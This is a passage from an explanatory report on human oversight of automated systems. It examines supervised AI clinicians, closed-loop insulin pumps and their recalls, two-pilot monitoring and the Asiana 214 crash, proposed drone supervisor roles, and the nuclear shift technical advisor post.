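AMIE could realistically fail to ask an important question. Each scenario came with ten warning signs that an interviewer might ask about, and AMIE covered 64% of them on average. Both groups of clinicians covered fewer, and a good doctor wouldn't necessarily ask about all ten. But a reviewer may find it hard to notice what is missing from a long, fluent note, just as radiologists find it harder to spot a cancer that the AI has not marked.

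A clinic could combine the two designs by using later review for most patients and having a doctor on call whom the AI or the patient could bring into the chat when a warning sign appeared. That would depend on the AI or the patient recognising the sign. Neither study tested this arrangement.

### Larger trials

Neither AMIE study compared supervised AI with ordinary care in real patients, but a larger trial may do so. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in February that Google and the US healthcare provider Included Health would recruit patients across the country once an ethics board had approved the plan. The companies plan to compare the AI with standard clinical practice, but they do not say in the announcement who would supervise it. The trial would need to vary the supervision, as well as whether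 the AI is used, to help settle who should oversee such a system.

Google DeepMind is developing an "AI co-clinician" that supports patients while doctors keep authority over their care. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, experienced doctors outperformed it in a simulation, particularly at identifying critical warning signs. If that holds in practice, a supervisor would help most in cases with such signs, where a delay would also do the most harm.

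### Services already in use

Some companies already have doctors review what an AI tells patients. Both AMIE papers describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. Each conversation is assigned to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. This falls between the two AMIE designs, since the doctor doesn't have to watch continuously but can still step in soon after a bad reply. Counsel Health, an American company, reports that it has spent two years building a similar system that runs under physician oversight. At K Health, an AI interviews the patient first, but the clinicians who review the transcript then deal with the patient themselves, which combines the roles of supervisor and treating clinician.

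Utah is testing how far a doctor can withdraw. Since January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive state laws for promising technology, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

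The pilot's oversight changes in phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) instead reports that the first phase covers 250 decisions in each class of drug, which could make it last much longer.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At these rates, doctors would disagree with six or seven recommended renewals in every 100 requests. In the second phase, those patients could already have a 30- to 90-day supply by the time a doctor objected. The sample was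 small, and a doctor's disagreement does not prove that a renewal was dangerous. But it would be hard to justify dropping the advance check without knowing why the doctors disagreed.

The doctors who reviewed the renewals work for Doctronic, which expects to move to full automation soon. They are separate from the AI's users, but their employer benefits if the AI looks reliable. Utah's AI policy office has begun an independent review. The pilot also has an oversight board of five AI specialists, but Perrone reports that none of them is a doctor. The head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 members of the licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions.

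Pharmacists may be the most independent check on individual renewals. They can see which renewals the AI generated and question any of them before handing over the medicine. Under the agreement, though, a pharmacist with doubts refers the case to a Doctronic doctor.

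## Automated insulin delivery: the patient as operator and overseer

Both AMIE studies had a doctor to check what the AI did, but many people with type 1 diabetes depend day and night on an automated system that no professional watches. Their bodies have stopped producing insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they must replace it for life. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones in the blood.

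The usual automated system is a hybrid closed loop. As Edris, Mohamad and colleagues explain in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), a sensor measures glucose under the skin every one to five minutes. An algorithm on the pump or a phone predicts the glucose level over the coming hours, and the pump gives more or less insulin based on that prediction. The system is "hybrid" because the user must still count carbohydrates and enter meals. The algorithm handles background insulin and makes corrections between meals and overnight.

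In Baum and Laux's terms, the patient is a gate for mealtime doses, which depend on her entering the meal, and a switch for background insulin, which continues unless she stops it. Many insulin delivery algorithms come from conventional control engineering and don't use machine learning. Gaube and colleagues still treat insulin delivery as a test case for their oversight framework, since someone has to watch the system and step in whatever software it runs.

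### Who watches the pump

Gaube and colleagues give real-time oversight to the patient or a carer. Other people look at the data later:

| Who | What they look at | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, sometimes a parent, carer or school nurse | Glucose trend, insulin log, alarms, physical symptoms | Several times an hour | Accept a suggested dose, give a manual one, change the target, prick a finger to check, switch off the automation |
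| Clinicians | Time in the target range, recurring highs and lows | Usually every quarter | Change the settings, retrain the user |
| Manufacturer's engineers and data scientists | Logs and incident reports from many users | When incidents or trends appear | Update the software |

The patient has a stronger reason to catch a mistake than any overseer with a productivity target. She also has evidence that nobody else has, because she may feel shaky or sweaty when her glucose is low but the sensor shows it as normal. But low glucose can also cause confusion, so the error may leave her unable to correct it. Doctors usually define a severe low as one that requires another person's help.

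She does this work without professional training. When the patient is a young child, a parent usually operates and oversees the system, and may have no medical training either. Some families have had little time to learn. In one trial that Edris and colleagues reviewed, researchers assigned young people to a closed loop or standard treatment within 21 days of diagnosis. Bainbridge's worry about lost skill applies differently to patients who start this way, because they may never have had much practice at the manual dosing they need when the system fails.

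The clinician's review can correct settings that don't suit the patient, but it can also go wrong. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces about 26,000 readings in three months, so the clinician works from summaries. If the patient was lying on the sensor, the log shows a low that looks much like a real one. Unless someone recorded a finger-prick result, the clinician could mistake a run of false lows for a reason to reduce the patient's insulin.

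### Two faults in the night

Suppose a ten-year-old boy rolls onto his sensor at 2 a.m. The pressure makes it read 60 mg/dL when his blood glucose is really 120, within the usual target range of 70 to 180. The algorithm cuts his insulin, and an alarm wakes his mother. She has to decide whether the low is real. If it is, he needs sugar at once, but if it isn't, sugar would push his glucose up. She can look for sweating, move him off the sensor and prick his finger to test his blood. If the meter shows 120, she gives no sugar and checks that the insulin restarts.

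If she sleeps through the alarm, his glucose may climb while he gets too little insulin. She might then have to give a correction dose and stay awake, because that dose and the insulin the algorithm resumes delivering could together cause a real low.

*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes a ten-year-old whose carers dealt with this pattern repeatedly. They intervened on 12 of 14 nights, for about one to two hours each time, and gave 18 manual corrections during the fortnight. After a correction they typically watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes. The frequent alarms gradually made them less responsive. Altnickel counted 14 episodes below 70 mg/dL without separating real lows from false ones, a problem the carers also faced at the bedside. This was a selected fortnight for one child, so it gives an idea of how demanding the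 job can be but not of how often it is that demanding.

Now suppose the boy's sensor works but the tube that carries his insulin kinks at 11 p.m. His glucose rises, and the algorithm responds with more insulin, which doesn't reach him. Pumps hold only rapid-acting insulin, so an interruption can lead to ketoacidosis within hours, according to the case report *Infusion-Site MSSA as the Source of Confirmed Toxic Shock Syndrome*. The pump may detect the blockage and sound an alarm. If it doesn't, his mother has to notice that his glucose keeps rising despite the extra insulin. The screen may mislead her, because its estimate of the insulin still working in his body can include doses that never reached him.

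She then needs to test for ketones, replace the tube, give insulin by injection and get medical help if the ketones are high. The review *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* reports that guidelines recommend that users carry a backup injection device and learn to monitor ketones. She has to doubt the reading when the boy lies on his sensor, but trust it and doubt the pump when the tube kinks.

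### Better glucose control, more ketoacidosis

Even with these faults, the systems control glucose better than the alternatives. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials with 901 participants in total. Automation increased the time glucose stayed in the target range by 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 13.7), or nearly three hours a day.

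The gain was 19.7 points at night and 8.5 during the day, so automation helped most while the overseer was probably asleep. This makes sense because insulin is easier to automate overnight, when there are no meals or sports to deal with. The patients in the comparison groups were also asleep, and most of them had no algorithm to adjust their insulin.

The trials found no clear difference in severe lows, but the estimate was very imprecise (risk ratio 1.70, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 4.60). Seven of the eight cases of ketoacidosis were in the automated groups. Those groups were larger, which explains some of the imbalance, and eight cases are too few to show whether automated delivery raises the risk.

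A much larger study found the same pattern. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues (2025) used records of 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 from 250 diabetes centres, most of them followed for one to two years. About half used a closed loop. The rest had a sensor and a pump but adjusted the insulin themselves, which is called an open loop.

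| | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 64% | 52% |
| Severe lows per 100 patient-years | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Comas from low glucose per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Chance could explain the difference in severe lows but is less likely to explain the other differences. If automation caused those, it led to about one extra case of ketoacidosis for every 130 patients treated for a year and prevented about one coma for every 340. The researchers did not assign the treatments at random, and although they adjusted for known differences between the groups, others may remain.

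The risk was concentrated in patients whose average glucose was already high. Among those with an HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over the previous few months) of at least 8.5%, the rate of ketoacidosis was 5.25 per 100 patient-years with a closed loop and 1.53 without. These patients may find it hardest to keep up with the work the system leaves to them. Karges and colleagues call for more education, and the German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports that they also advise monitoring ketones closely when a patient's condition may be worsening.

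The algorithm itself seems to cause few of these emergencies. In the trials that Edris and colleagues reviewed, investigators blamed ketoacidosis on tubing failures or on patients not using the device as instructed. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, a study of more than 8,600 users of one system, found 13 reported cases in over 500,000 days of use. The closed loop was not running in six, and four involved failure of the tubing or its connection to the body. Seven of the 11 severe lows apparently followed manual doses that were too large.

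These findings are reassuring about the software but less so about the patient's oversight of it. When a tube fails and nobody notices for hours, the patient has missed the sort of problem she was there to catch. Blaming the behaviour of a patient who may be 14 years old also risks making her a "liability sink", as Lawton and colleagues feared for doctors. She can't make herself safe just by stopping the pump, because she must then get insulin some other way within a few hours. A radiologist who switches off her AI tool can still read the scans.

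### Faults without an alarm

Sleeping patients rely on alarms, and several recent recalls involved faults that might not trigger one. The Omnipod 5 is an automated system with a small disposable pump, called a pod, that sticks to the skin. In March 2026 its manufacturer, Insulet, began recalling pods with a small tear in the internal tubing. Insulin could leak inside the pod without setting off any alarm, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026). By 17 April, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault.

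The FDA's database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026), covers 1,240,115 units and explains that the alarms were unreliable because neither detected the leak directly. One sounded only if enough insulin leaked to short-circuit the electronics. The other appeared if glucose stayed high for so long that the algorithm reached its limit on automatic doses.

A patient who suspects that a pod has failed normally replaces it. In this case the new pod could have the same tear, and the FDA warned that using more than one affected pod in a row raised the risk. Insulet wrote to users again in April to clarify that they might be unable to detect the defect. The FDA told users not to rely only on alarms, but they cannot follow that advice while asleep.

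In May Insulet recalled other pods because of a tear just above the skin. The FDA's notice, also called *Insulin Pump Recall*, says that users might notice wetness or the smell of insulin but could also miss the leak. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries by 20 May.

Insulet's most useful response to the first fault was probably to contact users when they activated a pod from an affected lot. A single patient sees one night of unexplained high glucose, but a manufacturer can compare reports from thousands of patients. Warning users at activation can prevent harm without expecting them to find a tear they can't see.

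Sometimes the system detects the danger but the alarm doesn't reach the patient. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* (2025) concerned handheld Dexcom receivers whose speakers could fail to sound when glucose was dangerously high or low. The notice lists at least 56 reported injuries and no deaths. MedTech Dive reported that the recall covered more than 700,000 receivers. The receivers still vibrated and showed an on-screen warning, according to Dexcom (2025), but a device vibrating on a bedside table could easily fail to wake someone.

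The FDA notice repeats Dexcom's advice that patients test the speaker each time they charge the device, but warns that a speaker that passes may still fail later. Bainbridge pointed out that somebody must notice when an alarm is broken. Here that person is the patient, who may find out only after sleeping through a period of dangerously low blood sugar.

False readings can do even more damage. Abbott recalled some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because they showed glucose as lower than it was, which could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026). The notice advises patients to use a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. A sleeping patient can't make that comparison,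 and a closed loop using such a sensor could reduce her insulin without waking her.

### A second person at a distance

Hiring someone to watch the system would be very expensive, because covering one patient around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. A monitoring centre could share its staff among many patients by responding only to alarms, but someone would still have to be with the patient to prick a finger or replace a tube.

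Separate real-time oversight therefore comes mostly from families and schools. Apps let parents follow a child's glucose on their own phones, which is especially useful when a teenager operates the system alone. How much this helps depends on which part has failed:

| Fault | What the parent's phone shows | What someone must do |
|---|---|---|
| The child is lying on the sensor | The same false low | Move the child and check with a finger prick |
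| The pod leaks or the tube blocks | The true rise in glucose | Test for ketones, replace the pod or tube, give insulin by injection |
| The child's receiver makes no sound | The true reading, with an alarm of its own | Wake the child and treat the high or low |

If the child's receiver fails to sound an alarm, the parent can still hear it on her own phone. But a false sensor reading misleads both parent and child because they rely on the same sensor. A second person then helps mainly by checking the child in some other way, which usually means being in the room.

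At school, a nurse or teacher may be able to do that. But if the parent and the nurse both receive the alarm, each may assume that the other has dealt with it. Gaube and colleagues had the same worry about the two overseers of a hiring system. The school and the family therefore need to agree on who acts first, and on what happens when the nurse is away or the child is in a sports lesson.

At night, a child's parents are usually asleep too, so they also depend on an alarm. An adult who lives alone can share her glucose readings with a friend, but the friend would have to wake up to help, and would need a key if the patient didn't answer the phone.

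## Aviation: two pilots, air traffic controllers and drone supervisors

On an airliner, a second trained pilot is already in the cockpit and within reach of the controls, whereas someone who could help a patient with a failed insulin pump may be asleep or across town. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the two pilots' roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any actual or possible departure from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary.

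### The second pilot's job

The pilot flying often controls the aircraft's path by entering settings for the autopilot, which steers, and the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power. She operates the automation and is also its first overseer, because she has to check that it follows her settings. The pilot monitoring oversees the automation and the colleague using it. He also has operating tasks, such as talking to air traffic control and setting the flaps.

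The monitoring pilot can't know what the pilot flying is thinking, so the two rely on callouts, which are short spoken reports. When the pilot flying changes an autopilot mode, she names the new mode aloud. He can then check that the display shows the same mode and that it suits that point in the flight. If he sees the speed dropping, he calls that out and she corrects it.

The FAA replaced the term "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring" in *AC 120-71A* (2003) because research, accident data and pilots' experience showed that monitoring was vital. In 2015 the agency found that airline manuals still didn't always define the roles of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring clearly, as the trade publication AIN reported in *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015). It encouraged airlines to define both roles clearly and to have the pilots swap them whenever another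 task would distract the pilot flying. One pilot hands over aloud and the other accepts aloud, so that both know who is flying.

Either pilot can fly or monitor. The captain decides before each flight who will fly it, or who will fly which parts, according to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, a reference article for pilots. If they take turns, the pilot monitoring has recently done the job he is watching, as Bainbridge thought a capable monitor should.

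The captain is in command whichever pilot is flying. US airline rules in the eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* give the captain authority over the rest of the crew "without limitation". When the captain is flying, the first officer therefore has to correct their own boss. The same rules require a pilot who is seated at the controls but not flying to carry out the airline's monitoring duties. They also ban tasks unrelated to safety during taxi, take-off and landing and in most flight below 10,000 feet, which protects both pilots' attention.

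The pilot monitoring has a very strong reason to catch mistakes, because a crash could kill him too. But he isn't very independent of the pilot flying. He sits in the same cockpit, reads much the same displays, has usually had the same airline's training, and may be just as tired. He also gets little feedback on his own lapses, and the FAA's 2017 guidance lists this among the barriers to good monitoring. If he forgets to check the speed for half a minute, the speed is usually fine, so he never learns of the lapse.

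### Asiana Airlines flight 214

A committee advising the FAA named the crashes of Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana Airlines flight 214 as leading examples of poor monitoring. The Asiana aircraft, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents.

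The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, with 33.5 hours of supervised flying in it. The instructor monitoring him was in command of the flight and had full authority to take over. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer.

Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, traces the approach using the official report. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent themselves, and they came in too high. Within the last few miles, the trainee selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. But he had already set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle, which put the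 autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. In this mode it no longer controlled the speed, although he believed it always did.

| Height | State of the aircraft | What the people watching said or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,400 feet | 900 feet above the correct path | The instructor said they seemed a little high |
| 1,300 feet | 165 knots, with the autothrottle in HOLD | The instructor said "speed" and then "It's high" |
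| Between 1,300 and 500 feet | Descending at up to 1,800 feet per minute | The observer warned three times about the rate of descent |
| Just below 500 feet | Close to the target speed of 137 knots but slowing, with the engines at idle | The instructor said they were on the correct path |
| 219 feet | About 130 knots and far too low | The instructor said "It's low" |
| Below 100 feet | Slowing to 103 knots | The instructor pushed the engine levers forward and called for the landing to be abandoned |

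The instructor was watching and spoke up, but he didn't identify the fault. When he said "speed" at 1,300 feet, the trainee answered with the target speed and selected 137 knots on the control panel. The reply sounded correct, but the autothrottle was no longer holding any speed, so the new setting had no effect. At 219 feet, about 20 seconds from the runway, the instructor said "It's low", which could have meant the height or the speed. The trainee apparently took it to mean the height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

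The best chance to prevent the crash came at 500 feet, roughly 35 seconds from the runway. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at that height. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. Either problem was enough reason to abandon the landing, but the instructor let the approach continue. Most pilots apparently would have done the same. According to industry figures in the official report, crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing.

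### Why three people missed the same fault

None of the three pilots noticed that the autothrottle had gone into HOLD. The instructor had missed the first step towards this fault, when the trainee selected "flight level change". The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives two likely reasons. The trainee did not call out the selection, and the instructor was probably busy with operating work of his own, changing the flaps.

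The instructor's handling of the controls also removed a chance to save the flight. Each pilot had a switch for a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed and held 137 knots. Asiana's informal practice on a visual approach was to turn both off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor followed this practice loosely, so the two switches were never off together.

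A more attentive colleague might not have been enough, because other Asiana pilots and instructors showed similar mistaken beliefs about the autothrottle when interviewed. Investigators also found faults in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. A second pilot who has had the same training is a poor safeguard against errors in that training.

Overseeing also required skills of its own. The instructor had more than 12,000 flight hours, over 3,200 of them in 777s, but this was his first flight as an instructor. He had never supervised a trainee on a passenger flight with an experienced instructor watching. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to give new instructors this supervised practice, reinforce callouts, and have pilots fly by hand more often. The agency believed that with more manual practice in the 777, the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling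 speed and added power.

The low-speed warning came too late as well. It was designed to prevent a stall at cruising height, where a crew has more room to recover. The NTSB wanted a warning for landings that also accounted for the aircraft's height and how long the engines need to produce power.

This accident shows how a second pilot can fail, but not how often that happens. When a monitoring pilot catches a mistake, there is usually no accident to report, so estimating the benefit of a second pilot requires experiments that compare crews with people working alone.

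### Oversight from the ground

Airline pilots also have an overseer outside the cockpit. Under US rules for scheduled flights, a dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility with the captain for planning and releasing the flight, then monitors its progress. The dispatcher can cancel or replan the flight if she or the captain thinks it can't continue safely. She may assess a storm on the route more clearly than two tired pilots would, but she can't see which mode the autothrottle is in. If she learns of an emergency in flight, she must tell the captain and find out what he has decided. She takes charge only if she can't reach the pilots.

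Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division in air traffic control. Controllers use AI tools that forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict the paths of aircraft, warn of possible collisions and suggest how to avoid them. Each controller oversees these tools while directing the aircraft in one sector of airspace. When she accepts, changes or rejects a suggestion, she is doing her ordinary work and also overseeing the AI in real time.

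Suppose the software suggests turning an aircraft left to keep it away from another. The controller knows the turn would take it towards a third aircraft about to enter from the next sector, so she rejects the suggestion and tells the pilot to climb. If the tool keeps making such mistakes, she can temporarily switch off that function and work manually. A separate overseer would struggle to decide in time whether to reject the suggestion, because he would have to understand the traffic in her sector as well as she does.

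The supervisor, by contrast, watches several sectors at once, looking for conflicts between them and for controllers with too much or too little traffic. He can split a busy sector between two controllers or merge two quiet ones. Managing workload this way helps with AI oversight even if he never looks at an AI suggestion, because an overloaded controller has less time to question the software. He can also disable a faulty system. Gaube and colleagues place him in the real-time layer alongside the controllers.

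Other people review the tools over weeks or months. Experienced controllers, including supervisors, look for errors that recur across sectors. Safety engineers trace the causes, and developers use logs of accepted and rejected suggestions to correct the software. Gaube and colleagues write that, in most organisations, a change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

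Compliance staff are more clearly separate from the people who run operations, a separation that Gaube and colleagues specify. Internal compliance officers and audit teams check the organisation against aviation rules, and can demand evidence or suspend a system or a person. An auditor who isn't responsible for delays can more easily insist on switching off a tool that keeps traffic moving.

Aviation therefore gives the person who uses the automation part of the job of overseeing it. She is expected to catch its immediate mistakes, while others at higher levels watch her workload, look for recurring faults and enforce the rules. In the cockpit, a colleague beside her does some of both jobs. Gaube and colleagues used air traffic control as a worked example of who should do what under their framework, but they did not measure how many AI errors each layer catches.

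### One pilot during the cruise

The most serious challenge to the two-pilot cockpit is a proposal to leave one pilot alone at the controls for part of the flight. Dubois explains in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate* that in extended minimum-crew operations, this would happen during the cruise. Single-pilot operations could have one pilot for the entire flight.

The Asiana aircraft carried four pilots so that two could rest while the other two flew. If one pilot could fly alone while a colleague slept, airlines could presumably carry fewer pilots on long flights and save money. US rules do not allow this. A pilot may leave the controls briefly to use the toilet, but as of July 2026, one who takes a rest period must still have a qualified replacement.

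Manufacturers' case for smaller crews depends on better automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cited continued technological progress, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and industry's needs as reasons for studying them. FLYER, a British aviation magazine, shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while the pilots' hands hovered over the controls. If an aircraft can do that, a pilot may have little to do for hours during the cruise, and a second pilot watching may add little. A pilot who rested during the cruise could also be more alert for the landing.

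A successful automatic landing doesn't show that one person can handle the flight when the automation fails. EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study this question. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluates the study's simulator experiments, which covered both normal flight and failures. The study's final report, published in June 2025, concluded that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

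According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the main unresolved risks were that the lone pilot might fall ill, become tired or doze off, and that nobody would cross-check her actions. These risks can make each other worse. A drowsy pilot is more likely to choose a wrong setting and less likely to notice it. A colleague beside her might notice both the setting and the drowsiness.

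The sleeping colleague would be a backup, but waking him takes time. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, he would also need to find out what was happening before he took over, and he might have little time for that after an alarm.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that the Air Line Pilots Association had strongly opposed the plan. The international pilots' federation IFALPA called the study a validation of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict", in a statement carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that critics also say the push for smaller crews is commercial. Unions have an economic interest too, since smaller crews would mean fewer jobs, but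 neither side's motives show whether a lone pilot would be safe.

The finding is also narrower than "Rules Out" in the AFM headline suggests. Equal safety was not demonstrated, which doesn't mean that one pilot was shown to be more dangerous. That is still a good reason to keep two pilots, because companies that want to remove a safeguard should have to show that they can replace it. The Asiana crash is weak evidence for either side. Three pilots were in the cockpit, but the plane was landing, and extended minimum-crew operations would still have two pilots at the controls during landing.

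EASA paused its work in June 2025 and said that more research and new technology were needed first. Dharma (2025), in *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations*, lists better ways to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and automate safety functions. Airbus was expected to continue its research, and EASA's *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* describes its findings as input for a rule-making task on extended minimum-crew operations, so the idea may return with a redesigned cockpit. A health monitor could sound an alarm if the lone pilot fell asleep, but it would not replace everything a colleague does, such as noticing when a pilot who is awake chooses the wrong autopilot mode.

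### Drones without a pilot

Small commercial drones in the United States mostly fly under rules that require a pilot or a chain of observers to keep them in sight. Companies need an individual waiver to fly them out of sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, that would make these flights routine. The proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), covers uses such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveying.

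The FAA expects these flights to be mostly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising them, as DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) describes the plan. It therefore proposed two jobs in place of the traditional pilot:

| | Operations supervisor | Flight coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Overall safety, compliance with the rules and adequate staff training | Tactical oversight of flights |
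| Authority | Final authority over the safe and secure operation of all the company's drones | Works under the operations supervisor's final authority |
| Closest layer in Gaube and colleagues' framework | Systemic and compliance oversight | Real-time oversight |

Autonomy Global (2025) summarizes the supervisor's duties, and *Part 108 Explained*, by the training company Pilot Institute, quotes the FAA on the supervisor's final authority. *New FAA Regulations*, by Drone U, another training company, describes the coordinator's tactical role. The proposal uses "operator" for the company responsible for the drones, which can cause confusion because neither its supervisor nor its coordinator would normally fly them.

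Suppose a company has ten drones delivering parcels over a suburb. The flight coordinator sees that one is losing battery power unusually fast and orders it to land to protect the people below. The operations supervisor may not be watching when this happens. But if the same fault appears on three drones in a week, she can ground the fleet and have the batteries checked so that the cause can be fixed.

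This arrangement separates the jobs more clearly than a cockpit does, but it loses some of the cockpit's advantages. A coordinator who mostly watches autonomous flights is prone to the vigilance decrement, as are people who supervise automated cars remotely. Unlike a pilot, she is in no danger if a drone falls. She and the supervisor also work for the same company, so an independent job title would not protect either of them from pressure to keep deliveries moving.

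The FAA doesn't think these workers need pilot certificates, arguing that certification doesn't suit the aircraft and operations it has in mind. An operations supervisor could instead qualify through training, experience or expertise, according to Pilot Institute. That makes sense if supervisors can only give simple commands, such as landing or returning to base, since nobody would have to fly the drone by hand. But someone still has to recognise when such a command would make things worse, such as when the nearest landing place is a crowded playground. Training for these jobs should therefore cover judging danger as well as using the software.

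The coordinator may also have to deal with aircraft that her system can't detect. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports and over the most densely populated areas. A pilot in a small aircraft could find it hard to see a drone in time, and without a broadcast the coordinator might not know that the aircraft was there. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

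The FAA sent a final version of the Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing the rule. Until the FAA publishes it, the operations supervisor and flight coordinator remain proposed roles, and their duties could still change.

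## Nuclear control rooms: the engineer added after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island, US regulators added an engineer to nuclear control rooms. Unlike the monitoring pilot in an airliner, the engineer could not take over the controls, and the regulators soon had to decide whether the role needed a separate person.

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 at the Pennsylvania plant's second reactor. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. A gauge also made it look as if the cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve, and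 the crew closed a backup valve.

Studies of the accident concluded that crews had to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal events, as Doane (2021) recounts in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*, a staff paper for the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of the NRC's first remedies was a new post, the shift technical advisor.

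### An engineer who could only advise

On 30 October 1979 the NRC told every operating plant to have an advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. Advisors needed a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. If something went wrong, they would help the shift supervisor work out what was happening and how to respond. NRC guidance gave them "no duties or responsibilities for manipulation of controls or command of operations".

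The NRC wanted the engineer to assess both accidents and what it called operating experience, according to a letter it sent after the accident. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the first function is real-time oversight and the second is closer to systemic oversight.

The plant did not need the advisor's approval to run, and she could not stop it herself, so in Baum and Laux's terms she was neither a gate nor a switch. This gave her some independence, because she had no operating decisions of her own to defend, but she could prevent harm only by convincing the supervisor.

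The NRC meant the post to be temporary. Plants might drop it once supervisors and senior operators were better qualified and control rooms had better displays, but the NRC never specified how much better the qualifications or displays had to be.

### The argument over merging the posts

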